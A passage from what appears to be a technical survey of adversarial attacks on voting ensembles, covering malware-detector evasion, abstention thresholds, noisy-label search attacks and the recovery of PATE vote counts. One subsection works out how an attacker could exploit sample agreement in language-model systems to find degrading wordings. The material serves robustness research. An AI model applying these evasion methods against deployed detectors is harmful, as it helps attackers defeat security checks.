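Dang and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, with a limit of 2,500 detector queries per file and no reuse of changes between files. They made evasion harder by lowering the fraction of votes needed to flag a file. At a threshold of 0.45, both methods succeeded on every file. At 0.35, where an attacker needs about 65% of the trees to vote "benign" instead of half, the label-only method succeeded on 35% of files and the score-guided one on 26%. On Hidost, a detector that isn't a voting ensemble, the success rates under its strictest threshold were 62% and 50%, respectively.

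Vote fractions may still be useful to an attacker. The label-only method got more information from the attacker's own test, because it used the number of changes a file could survive and not just whether the file still worked. The two methods also searched differently. Dang and colleagues offer the first difference as an explanation, which is plausible. They also suggest that the scores were unreliable because PDFrate could be fooled. This is less convincing, because a score can be a poor measure of whether a file is malicious and still accurately reflect how many trees' votes the attacker has left to change.

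An attacker can also use the published fraction to tell which files will be easy to disguise. Xu and colleagues found that files with starting scores below 0.95 mostly needed only short sequences of changes. In the label-only experiment, the files that took the most queries again had higher scores than the rest. An attacker with many files could submit each one once and start with those with the weakest majority against them. With labels alone, all 500 files would look the same at the start, because PDFrate rejects them all.

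If PDFrate hid its score, an attacker could still use another classifier for guidance. Xu and colleagues tested files that had evaded Hidost on PDFrate. For 388 of the 500 original files, these versions also evaded PDFrate, even though the search had never queried it. Versions that had evaded PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two original files. Whether another classifier can substitute for the hidden vote evidently depends on which one the attacker has.

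### Agreement among language-model samples

Some systems ask a language model the same question several times, return the most common answer and report the level of agreement as a measure of confidence. This is a majority vote with a published vote fraction, but the votes are random samples from one model instead of outputs from fixed members. The count can therefore change when the attacker resubmits the question, and a single count is only a noisy estimate of how often the model produces that answer.

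Even so, the vote count can reveal much that the majority answer does not. Suppose each query draws 21 independent samples and there are only two possible answers. If each sample is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong about once in 740,000 queries. If a change of wording lowers each sample's accuracy to 80%, the majority is still wrong only about once in 1,000 queries. An attacker who sees only the majority answer is unlikely to notice the difference, but one who sees the counts could detect it with about five queries for each wording.

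This calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the system doesn't reuse stored answers. It measures how quickly an attacker can see progress. A system's vulnerability also depends on whether the attacker can find wordings that lower the rate far enough, and the experiments with image classifiers and PDFrate don't measure whether attackers can find them.

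## Abstention as a third answer

A system can also use its members' agreement to decide whether to answer. It returns the leading label if that label's vote fraction reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. With n members, the threshold is equivalent to a minimum number of matching votes, κ. If κ is more than half of n, at most one label can qualify, so ties need no separate rule.

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2017) applied this idea to malware detectors. They found that an ensemble's prediction becomes unreliable once enough of its members disagree, and they used that disagreement to identify evasion attempts.

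### One boundary becomes two

With two labels, a plain majority vote has a single boundary between right and wrong answers. A stricter threshold replaces it with two boundaries. As an input moves away from the original, it first crosses an abstention boundary, where the system stops giving the correct label and abstains. Further out, it crosses an error boundary, where the system starts giving the wrong label.

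The members' distances give a lower bound on the distance to each boundary. Suppose all n members classify the original correctly, and d_i is again the distance to the nearest input that member i gets wrong. The system abstains once n − κ + 1 members no longer predict the correct label, so the abstention boundary is at least as far away as the (n − κ + 1)-th smallest d_i. An accepted error needs κ votes for the same wrong label, so the error boundary is at least as far away as the κ-th smallest d_i. For a bare majority of an odd number of members, the two counts are equal, and so are the bounds.

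In the three-member example, with boundaries at x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 3, a system that requires unanimity begins to abstain at (1,0) and (0,1), a distance of 1 from the original input. It accepts a wrong label only where all three members are wrong, and the nearest such point is (1.5,1.5), at a distance of 2.12. A plain majority vote fails at 1.41. Requiring unanimity therefore makes the smallest successful perturbation 50% longer, but the abstentions also reveal to an attacker where the first member dissents.

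### The threshold trade-off

The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold in a hypothetical ensemble of seven members. The distances assume flat boundaries at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the original. The last two columns assume that there are two labels and that each member is independently right on 90% of ordinary inputs.

| Matching votes required | Distance to abstention | Distance to accepted error | Ordinary inputs answered correctly | Ordinary inputs with no answer |
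|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no abstention | 2.00 | 99.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.41 | 2.45 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 2.65 | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority increases the distance to an accepted error by only 32%, and the system then refuses more than half of all ordinary inputs. A threshold of five votes looks better here because it cuts accidental errors from 0.27% to 0.02% while losing few answers. If the seven members shared one boundary, every distance in the table would be 1 and the threshold would give no protection.

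Real members agree more often than independent ones would, so requiring unanimity reduces performance less in practice. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) measured the reduction for BUZz, which abstains unless all its networks return the same label. Each network receives the image after its own secret transformation. For CIFAR-10, this transformation adds fixed random offsets to some pixel values and resizes the image.

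The attacker trained a substitute network with the whole training set and unlimited queries. The white-box method that generally worked best on the substitute took ten steps of 0.005 per pixel value, for an L-infinity size of up to 0.05. The last column gives the share of correctly labelled images for which the best attack got the system to accept a wrong label.

| System (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack success |
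|---|---|---|
| One transformed network, never abstains | 90% | 56% |
| Two transformed networks, must agree | 85% | 32% |
| Four transformed networks, must agree | 81% | 14% |
| Eight transformed networks, must agree | 76% | 7% |
| Two ordinary networks of different designs, must agree | 86% | 37% |
| One ordinary network, must be 95% confident | 86% | 23% |
| One ordinary network, must be 99% confident | 79% | 11% |

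With eight networks, 24% of unaltered images got a wrong label or none. The system gives a wrong label only if all eight networks choose it, so it can't do so more often than its most accurate network. If that network errs on about 10% of images, like the single transformed network in the table, at least 14% of unaltered images got no answer. Eight independent networks with 90% accuracy would all be right on only 43% of images, compared with the 76% observed, so the networks' mistakes must overlap heavily.

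Abstaining seems to provide much of the protection on CIFAR-10, with or without a vote. A single ordinary network that answered only when it was 99% confident did about as well as four transformed networks that had to agree. Confidence alone was less effective on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, where Mahmood and colleagues found that even a 99% threshold gave limited security. They point out that an attacker could use a substitute model to produce high-confidence mistakes.

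Adding networks eventually brings little overall benefit. With four networks, about 70% of all images were labelled correctly and then resisted the attack. With eight, about 71% did, because lower accuracy on unaltered images cancelled most of the gain in resistance.

### Abstaining because the sample is small

If the votes are random samples, a narrow lead may be due to chance. This matters in randomized smoothing methods, such as region-based classification, which take a vote among one network's labels for noisy copies of an image.

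Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 prediction rule abstains when the top label's lead over the runner-up is too small to trust. It computes the probability that fair coin tosses, one for each vote the two labels received, would split at least as unevenly as the votes did. It returns the top label only if this probability is at most a chosen α. The chance of returning a label that would not win with unlimited samples is then at most α.

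With α = 0.001 and 100 votes divided between two labels, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. With 1,000 votes, it needs about 553, or just over 55%. The required share approaches one half with more samples, so the abstention zone shrinks towards the plain-majority boundary. This rule protects against sampling error but, unlike a fixed threshold, adds almost no distance when there are many votes.

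### Whether an "unknown" answer stops the search

Chen and colleagues suggest that an extra "unknown" class for low-confidence inputs might make HopSkipJump and similar attacks ineffective. These attacks need to query the system near its boundary, and the new class would widen that boundary. They report no test of this.

An attacker can count each abstention as a failure. The function φ is then +1 for an accepted wrong label and −1 for anything else, so a binary search can still find its boundary. A targeted attack needs no change, because its φ is already −1 for every output except the chosen label.

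The direction estimate still works too, because at a typical point on the error boundary a single member is about to switch, as on the boundary of a plain majority. The error boundary, at the far edge of the abstention zone, is as sharp as before even if the zone is wide.

Requiring unanimity makes the search easier in the three-member example. If the attacker starts on the error boundary at (1.2,1.8), 2.16 from the original, and learns the exact normal, one round of HopSkipJump reduces the distance to 2.13, within 0.5% of the minimum. The attack zigzagged against the plain majority because the nearest error lay at a corner, whereas under unanimity the nearest error lies in the middle of a straight piece of the boundary. This is partly luck, because for the seven perpendicular members the nearest error would be at a corner where all seven boundaries meet.

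Unanimity does favour the attacker in one general way. With linear members and two labels, it makes the region of accepted errors convex, so the attacker can use the randomised method of Nelson and colleagues.

Finding a starting point is a more practical obstacle. An untargeted attack usually starts from random noise that the system mislabels, but diverse members may disagree about noise and make the system abstain. The attacker can instead start from an ordinary photograph from another class. Even the strictest version of BUZz labels about three in four such photographs correctly, so the attacker needs very few queries to find one that works.

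Starting from a photograph slows the search. Chen and colleagues started their targeted HopSkipJump attacks this way, and on the CIFAR-10 ResNet the median L2 perturbation after 1,000 queries was 2.53, compared with 0.56 for untargeted attacks. After 5,000 queries the targeted figure had fallen to 0.41, so the delay was less than 4,000 queries. Some of the delay came from requiring one particular label, which an attacker who faces abstentions doesn't have to do.

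### What an abstention gives away

An attacker can also infer from an abstention that some members have already changed their votes. If the ensemble answers only when all members agree, an abstention reveals the first dissent, just as labeling each vote "unanimous" or "split" would.

The attacker can use these abstentions to study the members separately. In the three-member example, a plain majority vote hides the points where each member's boundary comes closest to the original. Under unanimity, the attacker can see all three points, two on the abstention boundary and one on the error boundary.

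For the seven perpendicular members, an attacker could search in several directions, estimate the normal to each member's boundary where it meets the abstention boundary, and add the results into one perturbation that fools them all. Errors in the estimates would make this perturbation longer than necessary, and HopSkipJump could shorten it. But between the first dissent and the seventh, the system gives the same answer to every query, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change has helped.

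### Evidence from attacks

Mahmood and colleagues left hard-label searches out of their BUZz experiments, saying that such attacks need too many queries. Later, in *Besting the Black-Box* (2021), Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues tested barrier zones, a development of BUZz that also requires unanimity, against three hard-label attacks (the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS) and against attacks that use substitute models. They report that more than 85% of correctly labelled CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST images either kept their label or made the system abstain. An undefended network kept no correct labels under the boundary attacks.

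This is the most direct support for the suggestion that abstention hinders hard-label attacks. The networks' secret transformations may explain part of the result, although offsets and enlargement, unlike compression, shouldn't erase the tiny changes that HopSkipJump relies on. The results of such tests also depend heavily on how the attack treats an abstention. If φ counts every change of output as progress, HopSkipJump settles on the abstention boundary and returns images that the system refuses to label. The evaluation then records a success for the defence, although the attack never searched for an image that the system would mislabel.

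The PDFrate experiments avoid that problem. Blocking every file on which a malware detector abstains has the same effect as lowering the share of "malicious" votes needed to flag a file. When Dang and colleagues lowered that threshold, the success rate of their label-only attack fell from 100% to 35%. Requiring more agreement before accepting a file can therefore defeat many attacks within a fixed query budget, but it also blocks more harmless files.

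### How much detection can add

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on what any system can gain by abstaining. Such a system, which Tramèr calls a detector, is robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every perturbed input within ε, either gives the right label or abstains. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2.

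The classifier first runs the detector and returns its label if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the submitted input for another input that the detector does label, and returns that label. If an attacker has moved the original input by at most ε/2, the search must find something, because the original is within range and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct.

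A similar argument shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector abstains if any input within ε/2 of the submitted one gets a different label, so it accepts an error only if every input in that range gets the same wrong label. This can't happen when the submitted input is within ε of the original, because the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels the midpoint correctly.

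In the three-member example, this detector would withstand perturbations of up to about 2.83, twice the distance at which the plain majority fails. Requiring the same members to be unanimous would protect only up to 2.12. Disagreement therefore takes little computation to check, but it is an imperfect sign that an input is near the majority's boundary.

For neural networks, both searches are usually too hard to carry out. Tramèr argues that the equivalence still matters because the main limit on robustness seems to be the amount of training data, and the constructed classifier needs no more data than the detector. By that reasoning, a detector that resists 90% of attacks at 8/255 is as surprising as a classifier that resists 90% at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for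 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Researchers later broke many of these defences.

The same check casts doubt on BUZz's numbers as a measure of worst-case robustness. The eight-network version classified about 71% of images correctly and resisted the attack on them at a perturbation size of nearly 13/255. If that held for every possible perturbation, it would imply a classifier with 71% robust accuracy at about 6.4/255. That falls between the 79% at 4/255 and the 59.8% at 8/255 that Devvrit and colleagues measured for their best group of three. But those systems relied on adversarial training and BUZz's networks trained only on clean images, so a stronger attack would probably have fooled BUZz more often.

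### When the attacker wants an abstention

All these measurements count an abstention on a perturbed input as a success for the defence. That is wrong if the attacker benefits when the system fails to answer. Such an attacker can set φ to +1 for every output except the correct label and search for the abstention boundary. Random noise is then a convenient starting point, because the attacker only needs the ensemble members to disagree.

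A stricter threshold makes the system weaker against this attacker. Under unanimity, fooling the least robust member is enough, so the minimum distance falls from 1.41 to 1 in the three-member example and from 2 to 1 for the seven perpendicular members. The search is also quick. In the three-member example, an attacker who knows the exact normal and starts on the abstention boundary at (0.67, 1), a distance of 1.20, gets within 5% of the minimum in one round.

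The harm depends on what happens after an abstention. If a malware scanner lets undecided files through, an abstention is as useful to the attacker as a "benign" label. If it blocks them, someone who wants to cause disruption could get other people's harmless files blocked. If it sends them to human analysts, an attacker could overload the analysts.

In elections, a rejection can help the attacker directly. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds a faint pattern to candidate A's empty bubble so that a classifier reads it as filled. If the voter chooses candidate B, the ballot appears to have two votes. In the worst case, officials discard it, and B loses a vote even though the system never credits it to A. Here a rule about the whole ballot causes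 the rejection, but a classifier that abstained on suspicious bubbles could cause the same loss.

Acharya and colleagues generated adversarial bubbles with the hard-label attack ADBA, then printed and scanned them. CaiT, the largest of their eight models, misread 31% of the scanned bubbles, compared with 51% before printing. Six of the other seven models read all of theirs correctly. But when they tested each model on bubbles made to fool the others, every model made some mistakes. They also tested a two-model version of barrier zones, which was not completely robust.

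## Random voting and the recovery of hidden counts

An ensemble can also answer partly at random, so that the same image gets different labels on different queries. Some designers add randomness to confuse attackers, and others to protect the people whose data trained the members. It misleads a hard-label attacker who trusts every label. But an attacker who repeats a query can count how often each label comes back, and those frequencies depend on votes that the system never publishes.

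### Three places to add randomness

A randomized ensemble picks one member at random for each query and returns that member's label. Its main attraction is that it saves computation, because each query runs only one network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) study this design in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units inside a single network, has a similar effect, since each pattern of missing units acts as a slightly different member.

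A system can instead change the input at random. Region-based classification does this, as does the Gaussian version of randomized smoothing, which *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines formally.

A third option is to add random noise to each label's vote count and return the label with the highest noisy count. This does not change the members or the input.

| What changes between queries | What the label frequencies approach when an attacker repeats one query |
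|---|---|
| The member that answers | Each label's vote fraction |
| The input that the network sees (one draw per query) | The share of nearby inputs that get each label |
| The noise on the vote counts | Probabilities that depend on the gaps between the counts |

In the earlier example, seven members cast four votes for cat, two for dog and one for fox. A randomized ensemble that answers each query with the vote of one member, chosen uniformly at random, returns "cat" on 57% of queries. An attacker who knows there are seven members needs about 185 repeats to tell, with 95% confidence, that cat has four votes and not three or five. A few hundred repeats can therefore reveal vote fractions that a single query would not.

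### Why one wrong answer spoils a binary search

A binary search never returns to the half of the line it has discarded. Suppose the original image is at position 0, the wrongly labelled starting point is at 1, and the boundary is at 0.3. The first query, at 0.5, should return a wrong label, and the attacker should keep the half from 0 to 0.5. If the system returns the correct label instead, the attacker keeps the half from 0.5 to 1. Every point in that half should get a wrong label, so if the later answers are accurate, the search converges to 0.5, which is two thirds further from the original than the boundary is. If the boundary is at 0.7 and the first query returns a wrong label instead of the correct one, the search also converges to 0.5, but that point has the correct label and so isn't adversarial.

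In each search on a digit image, HopSkipJump halves the interval about 15 times. If each answer is false 5% of the time, 54% of searches contain at least one false answer. Early errors leave the attacker farthest from the boundary, but later ones matter too, because HopSkipJump's random changes are so small that they cross the boundary only from a point extremely close to it. Unless the false answer comes in the last few halvings, the attacker usually ends up too far away. All the random changes then fall on the same side of the boundary, and the direction estimate is only noise.

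The Boundary Attack has a related weakness. One false answer can make the attacker accept a point on the correct-label side. From there, true answers lead the attacker to reject nearly every proposal, so most of the steps it accepts result from further false answers.

### How PopSkipJump repairs the search

PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, replaces the binary search with one that expects false answers. It assumes that the chance of getting the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line towards the original image:

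p(x) = e + (1 − 2e) / (1 + exp(−4s(x − z))).

Here x is the position on the line, z is where the correct label becomes more likely than not, s is how steeply the chance of the correct label rises there, and e is the rate of false answers that remains far from the boundary. The attacker starts by treating all values of z, s and e on a grid as equally likely. After each answer, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the values that fit it and lower the rest, then queries the position where the answer should reveal most about z, s and e. One false answer shifts the estimate of z a little, and later answers can correct the error.

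A better estimate of z puts the attacker closer to the boundary, so the direction estimate will need fewer random changes. The attacker recalculates how many it will need after every ten queries or so, and stops searching once the latest batch of queries has changed that number by no more than the number of queries in the batch.

The estimates of e and s then determine how many random changes to use. If the boundary is sharp but a share e of the answers are flipped, a true answer of +1 averages (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e. The useful part of the direction estimate shrinks by that factor, while the noise along the boundary stays the same. In the noiseless accuracy formula, this multiplies a² by (1 − 2e)², so reaching the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many queries. The factor is 1.2 at a flip rate of 5%, 1.6 at 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 100 at 45%. Moderate noise therefore adds relatively few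 queries, but the number needed grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 50%.

PopSkipJump also makes much larger random changes than HopSkipJump. Where the label's probability changes gradually, a tiny step barely affects it, and detecting the difference would take a huge number of queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump's changes are about 0.55 times the current distance to the original, roughly 1,700 times as long as HopSkipJump's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that such long changes made no significant difference on noiseless single networks. They didn't test a vote among separately trained members, where long changes would blur the corners of the boundary more. Each change moves the image about 1% of the current distance across any one member's boundary, so an attacker within that range of a corner gets a mixture of normals.

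### What the attack achieved

On MNIST digits, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced a fixed share of an ordinary network's labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the median distance from the original image to the boundary in the direction each attack found. The distances are L2 sizes rescaled for the number of pixels, so they are useful only for comparing the attacks.

| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three repeats | Boundary Attack |
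|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.156 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.158 |

With one label in twenty replaced, HopSkipJump's distance more than tripled and the Boundary Attack failed almost completely, while PopSkipJump's distance stayed the same. At that noise level, PopSkipJump used a median of 17,856 queries, compared with 13,333 for HopSkipJump and 42,009 for HopSkipJump with every query repeated three times. Repeating helps because if each answer is wrong 5% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But it adds queries everywhere, even where the answers were already clear.

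PopSkipJump's query count rose by only 26% when noise rose from zero to 10%, less than the 56% that the flip-rate factor gives. One likely reason is that the noise affected the two sides of the boundary unequally. With ten classes, a random replacement for a wrong label is usually another wrong label, so the attacker sees few false answers on the adversarial side.

The researchers then tried four more realistic kinds of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10: dropout, Gaussian noise on the input, random cropping and resizing, and drawing the label from the network's output probabilities. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump came about as close to the original image as HopSkipJump did on the same network without randomness. They concluded that these defences add almost no robustness against hard-label attacks.

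That conclusion depends on how many queries the attacker can make. At high noise levels, some attacks took up to a million queries. A system that limits queries could therefore benefit from the randomness even though the boundary hasn't moved. The distances are also measured to the point where the correct and wrong labels are equally likely. An image at that point often still gets the correct label, so an attacker who needs a reliable error has to move the image somewhat further.

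### Picking one member at random

Estimating the direction takes many more queries when a randomly chosen member answers each query than when the same members take a plain majority vote. At a typical point on the boundary of a seven-member majority, crossing the pivotal member's boundary always changes the plain vote's label. If one random member answers, the crossing only raises the chance of a wrong label from 3/7 to 4/7. This is equivalent to flipping the plain vote's label 43% of the time, and an equally accurate estimate takes 49 times as many queries. In general, with two labels and an odd number n of members, the chance rises from (n − 1)/2n to (n + 1)/2n, the average answer (scoring the labels as +1 and −1) shrinks to 1/n of its plain-vote size, and the estimate takes n² times as many queries.

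But the attacker may not need to reach the majority's boundary. In the three-member example, the plain majority's nearest error is at a distance of 1.41 from the original, while the randomized ensemble returns the wrong label a third of the time just past (1,0), at a distance of 1. An attacker who can submit that image five times has an 87% chance of getting at least one error. Ordinary users also lose the benefit of the vote, because each answer comes from a single member and is only as reliable as that member.

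In white-box tests, these partial successes proved to be a serious weakness. Earlier work had reported that a randomized pair of networks was about 15 percentage points more robust than a single adversarially trained one. The attack used to measure this moved the image along the gradient of the members' average loss. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that, for linear members, this gradient can point towards a boundary that neither member has. For example, suppose one member errs when x1 exceeds 1, the other errs when x2 exceeds 1, and the perturbation can have a length of at most 1.2. Moving from the origin to (1.1,0) or (0,1.1) fools one member, but moving the full 1.2 along the diagonal reaches only (0.85,0.85), which fools neither.

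The newer attack, ARC, takes the ensemble's members one at a time. It adjusts the perturbation towards the current member's boundary and keeps the adjustment if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. For a pair of 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, accuracy was 61.1% under the old attack and 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network had 45.7% accuracy. In a separate test, three networks trained to have different weaknesses each resisted about 87% of the perturbations made for the others. Picking among them at random gave 43.4% accuracy under the old attack and 14.9% under ARC.

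Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived the condition under which picking randomly between two members is more robust than always using the better one. Let η1 and η2 be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each member, and let R be the share on which the attacker can fool each member separately but not both with the same perturbation. Random picking is better if and only if R is larger than the difference between η1 and η2. It is then best to pick each member half the time, which gives the attacker a success rate of (η1 + η2 − R)/2.

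If both members fail on 50% of inputs and R is 20%, the randomized pair fails 40% of the time. Its failure rate can't be lower than 25%, half that of one member. The original pair did badly because its second network was almost always easy to fool, which made the difference between η1 and η2 too large. Dbouk and Shanbhag also developed a training method whose randomized ensembles roughly match the robustness of other strong defences with far less computation, so the main argument for random picking is efficiency.

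### Voting over random draws helps the attacker

An operator who adds random noise to the input can give ordinary users a steadier label by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies, but this also gives the attacker a steadier label. If the network mislabels 30% of the noisy copies of some image, a system that uses one copy per query has a flip rate of 30% for that image, and the attacker needs 6.25 times as many queries as without noise. A majority vote over 25 copies lowers the flip rate to about 2% and the multiplier to 1.07. The operator then runs the network 25 times per query, and the attacker needs about one sixth as many queries as with one copy.

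Close to the boundary, the votes split almost evenly, so the label remains uncertain. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting the other label, a majority vote over 25 copies still returns that label 15% of the time. Adding copies narrows this uncertain zone but never removes it. The narrowing helps explain why HopSkipJump could succeed against region-based classification once Chen and colleagues stopped its binary search earlier.

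The vote also doesn't stop an attacker from working out how close the result was. If the attacker repeats the query 1,000 times and the majority of 25 dissents on about 2% of them, the attacker can calculate the 30% dissent rate for single copies, with a typical error of less than one percentage point. The typical error would be about 1.5 points with one copy per query, so the vote makes this estimate more precise. The inference fails if only 10% of copies dissent, because the majority then almost never changes, as with the language-model samples earlier.

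### PATE, a vote with noisy counts

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which adds noise to the counts for a different reason, to keep the training data private. A hospital, for example, may want to train a model on patients' records without exposing any of them. PATE divides the records into separate parts and trains one member, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on the labels of public data, and a student model learns from those labels.

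Each record belongs to only one teacher, so changing it can alter only one vote. The noise makes a change of one vote hard to detect. This gives the system differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one training record has only a limited effect on the probability of any output. The number ε measures how much the outputs could reveal, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Every answer adds to ε, and PATE stops answering once the total reaches a fixed limit.

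The original system used Laplace noise. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise, which has fewer extreme values, so the system returns the true winner more often for the same privacy loss. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compares a wider family of noise distributions and finds the Gaussian close to the best for this purpose.

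The system adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each label's vote count n_k, then returns the label with the highest total. With 250 teachers and σ = 40, a unanimous vote almost always produces the same label, while a vote of 117 to 99 often produces the runner-up.

An answer causes little privacy loss when the teachers agree strongly, because changing one vote then barely affects the outcome. Papernot and colleagues used this to limit the total loss. Their system first adds noise to the leading vote count and abstains if the result is below a threshold. On MNIST, it answered 286 queries with a privacy loss of 1.97, and the student reached 98.5% accuracy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it answered 3,098 queries with a privacy loss of 4.96.

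### How to recover the counts

Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, showed that an attacker can work out PATE's vote counts from its labels. The attacker knows σ, which PATE doesn't keep secret, and the number of teachers. The attack has three steps:

1. **Repeat one query.** The teachers cast the same votes every time, but the system draws new noise. The attacker records how often each label comes back.
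2. **Fit the counts.** For any proposed set of counts, the attacker can calculate how often each label should win. Starting with every count at zero, the attacker adjusts the counts by gradient descent until the calculated frequencies match the recorded ones.
3. **Fix the total.** Adding the same number to every count doesn't change which label wins, so the frequencies reveal only the gaps between counts. The attacker shifts all the counts equally until they add up to the number of teachers.

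The calculation in the second step considers each possible noisy count α for label k and asks how likely it is that every other label falls below it:

P(k wins) = ∫ f_k(α) ∏ F_i(α) dα, with the product over all labels i other than k.

Here f_k is the density of a normal distribution with mean n_k and standard deviation σ, and F_i(α) is the probability that label i's noisy count is below α. Wang and colleagues replaced the integral with a sum over values within 6σ of n_k.

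They simulated the attack on vote counts released from earlier PATE experiments, which used 250 teachers each for MNIST and SVHN. They chose 15 images from each dataset, five each with high, medium and low agreement. With σ = 40, the average share of votes that the attacker assigned to the wrong label was 0.11 on MNIST, with a privacy budget of 1.97, and 0.05 on SVHN, with a budget of 4.96. These errors correspond to about 27 and 12 of the 250 votes. The difference is probably due in part to the smaller MNIST budget, which allows fewer repeats.

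A second experiment limited the attacker to 10,000 queries instead of a fixed privacy budget, with σ = 40, 60, 80 and 100. More noise generally made the attack more accurate, and the error was often as low as 0.03. In many cases, more noise also reduced the privacy loss from the attacker's queries. PATE's accounting doesn't capture this leak because it measures what the answers reveal about individual training records. The attack reveals how the teachers voted on the attacker's own input, and differential privacy doesn't guarantee that those votes stay hidden.

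Wang and colleagues explain the effect of noise by noting that a dominant label "eclipses" the others. Suppose the vote is 250–0 among ten labels. With σ = 40, the ensemble returns a label other than the winner less than once in 20,000 queries, so 10,000 repeats will probably show only the winner. The attacker learns that the lead is large but cannot estimate the other counts. More noise makes the rarer labels appear more often, but too much obscures the vote counts. In a further test on one SVHN image, the error was highest near zero noise, fell as noise increased, and was rising again by σ = 400.

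### How much noise reveals the most

With two labels, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Let M be the vote margin of label A over label B. Each count gets its own noise with variance σ², so the noise in the difference has variance 2σ², and

P(A) = Φ(M / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This agrees with a bound that Papernot and colleagues proved for any number of labels, which becomes exact when there are two. The attacker measures how often A wins and solves for M.

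The next table applies the formula to a margin of 20 votes and 1,000 repeats. The last column is the standard error of the attacker's estimate, which is the sampling error in the frequency divided by the rate at which P(A) changes with M.

| Noise, σ | How often A wins | Times B appears in 1,000 queries | Typical error in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | practically always | 0 | no estimate, only a minimum of about 8 votes |
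| 5 | 99.8% | 2 | roughly 1.5 votes |
| 10 | 92.1% | 79 | 0.8 votes |
| 40 | 63.8% | 362 | 2.3 votes |
| 100 | 55.6% | 444 | 5.6 votes |

At σ = 2, the attacker learns the winner and almost nothing else. At σ = 10, the attacker can estimate the margin almost exactly, since with a fixed number of members the margin can change only in steps of two. The error is smallest at about σ = 9, or 0.45 times the margin, where B wins about 6% of the time, and it grows with more noise. The same ratio minimizes the error for any margin, and 1,000 repeats then give the margin to within about 4%.

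Wang and colleagues don't report this optimum, which comes from applying the two-label formula, but a result from signal processing confirms it. Mezghani, Antreich and Nossek (2010), in *Multiple Parameter Estimation With Quantized Channel Output*, studied how to estimate a hidden signal level when a receiver records only whether each noisy measurement is positive or negative. They found that the relative error is smallest when the squared level is 2.48 times the noise variance. Substituting M for the level and 2σ² for the variance gives σ = 0.45M. Engineers call it stochastic resonance when some noise improves a coarse measurement.

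The rule fits Wang and colleagues' results reasonably well. Their noise range of σ = 40 to 100 would work best for measuring margins of about 89 to 222 votes. In 28 of the 30 votes they attacked, the leader beat the runner-up by more than 89 votes, so σ = 40 was below the optimum and more noise should have helped. The other two votes had margins of 18 and 36, for which the best σ would be about 8 and 16. But the attacker has to estimate the counts for all ten labels, and most labels trail the leader by well over 100 votes even when the top two are close. Higher noise can therefore reduce the total error while making the margin between the top two harder to measure.

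### From counts to an attack

Wang and colleagues used the counts to infer private attributes. They trained 250 random forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using census records without the education columns. They guessed that a person held a PhD if fewer than 75% of the forests agreed on the prediction. In a test set with equal numbers of people with and without PhDs, 75% of those guesses were right. They got similar results in a test on 20 people using counts recovered from noisy labels. A rough estimate of the counts is enough for this attack. With σ = 40 and 75% agreement, the losing label is returned on 1.4% of queries, so the attacker only has to judge whether it appears more or less often than that.

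They didn't use the counts to search for adversarial examples, which would require far more queries. A search guided by vote counts has to detect when one member switches, which changes the margin by two. Starting from a margin of 20, detecting that change with reasonable confidence takes about 1,350 queries at each of the two inputs if σ = 10, and about 10,500 if σ = 40. If the system published its counts, one query at each input would be enough. Noisy labels therefore leak the same kind of information as published counts, but extracting it takes so many queries that an attacker may be unable to do it at every step. An attacker could still use a few such measurements to pick the easiest targets, as with PDFrate's published scores.

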